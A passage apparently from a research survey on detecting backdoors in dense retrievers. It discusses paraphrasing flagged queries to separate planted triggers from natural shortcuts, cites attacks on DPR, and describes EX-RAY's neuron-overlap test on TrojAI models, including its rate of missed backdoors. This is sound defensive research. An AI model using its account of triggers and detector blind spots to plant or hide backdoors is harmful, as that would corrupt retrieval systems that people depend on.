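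The defender can remove the feature that the flagged queries share by rewording them, then check whether the same passages still rank highly. If "Where was X born?" becomes "What is the birthplace of X?", the right passage should stay near the top. Removing "quillop" from the tulip query should make the umbrella passage drop far down the list. Removing the coffee machine's name would also make the right passage drop, so the defender should replace the name with a description, such as "coffee machine".

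This control has the most supporting evidence, although it comes from separate experiments. Fayyaz and colleagues showed that changing the form of a name lowers a clean retriever's scores. Long and colleagues showed that paraphrasing triggered questions almost eliminated their attack on DPR. Neither team tested whether the size of the change distinguishes planted triggers from natural shortcuts.

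*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tests a related control on image classifiers. It starts from a trigger that a backdoor scanner has reconstructed. It finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between images of two classes, also swap the predicted labels. It then finds the neurons that separate images with the trigger from the same images without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the classes, and EX-RAY treats it as natural.

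On thousands of models from the TrojAI competition, this method removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false positives but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. Nobody appears to have built a version for retrievers, which would need a substitute for the two classes, perhaps two topics.
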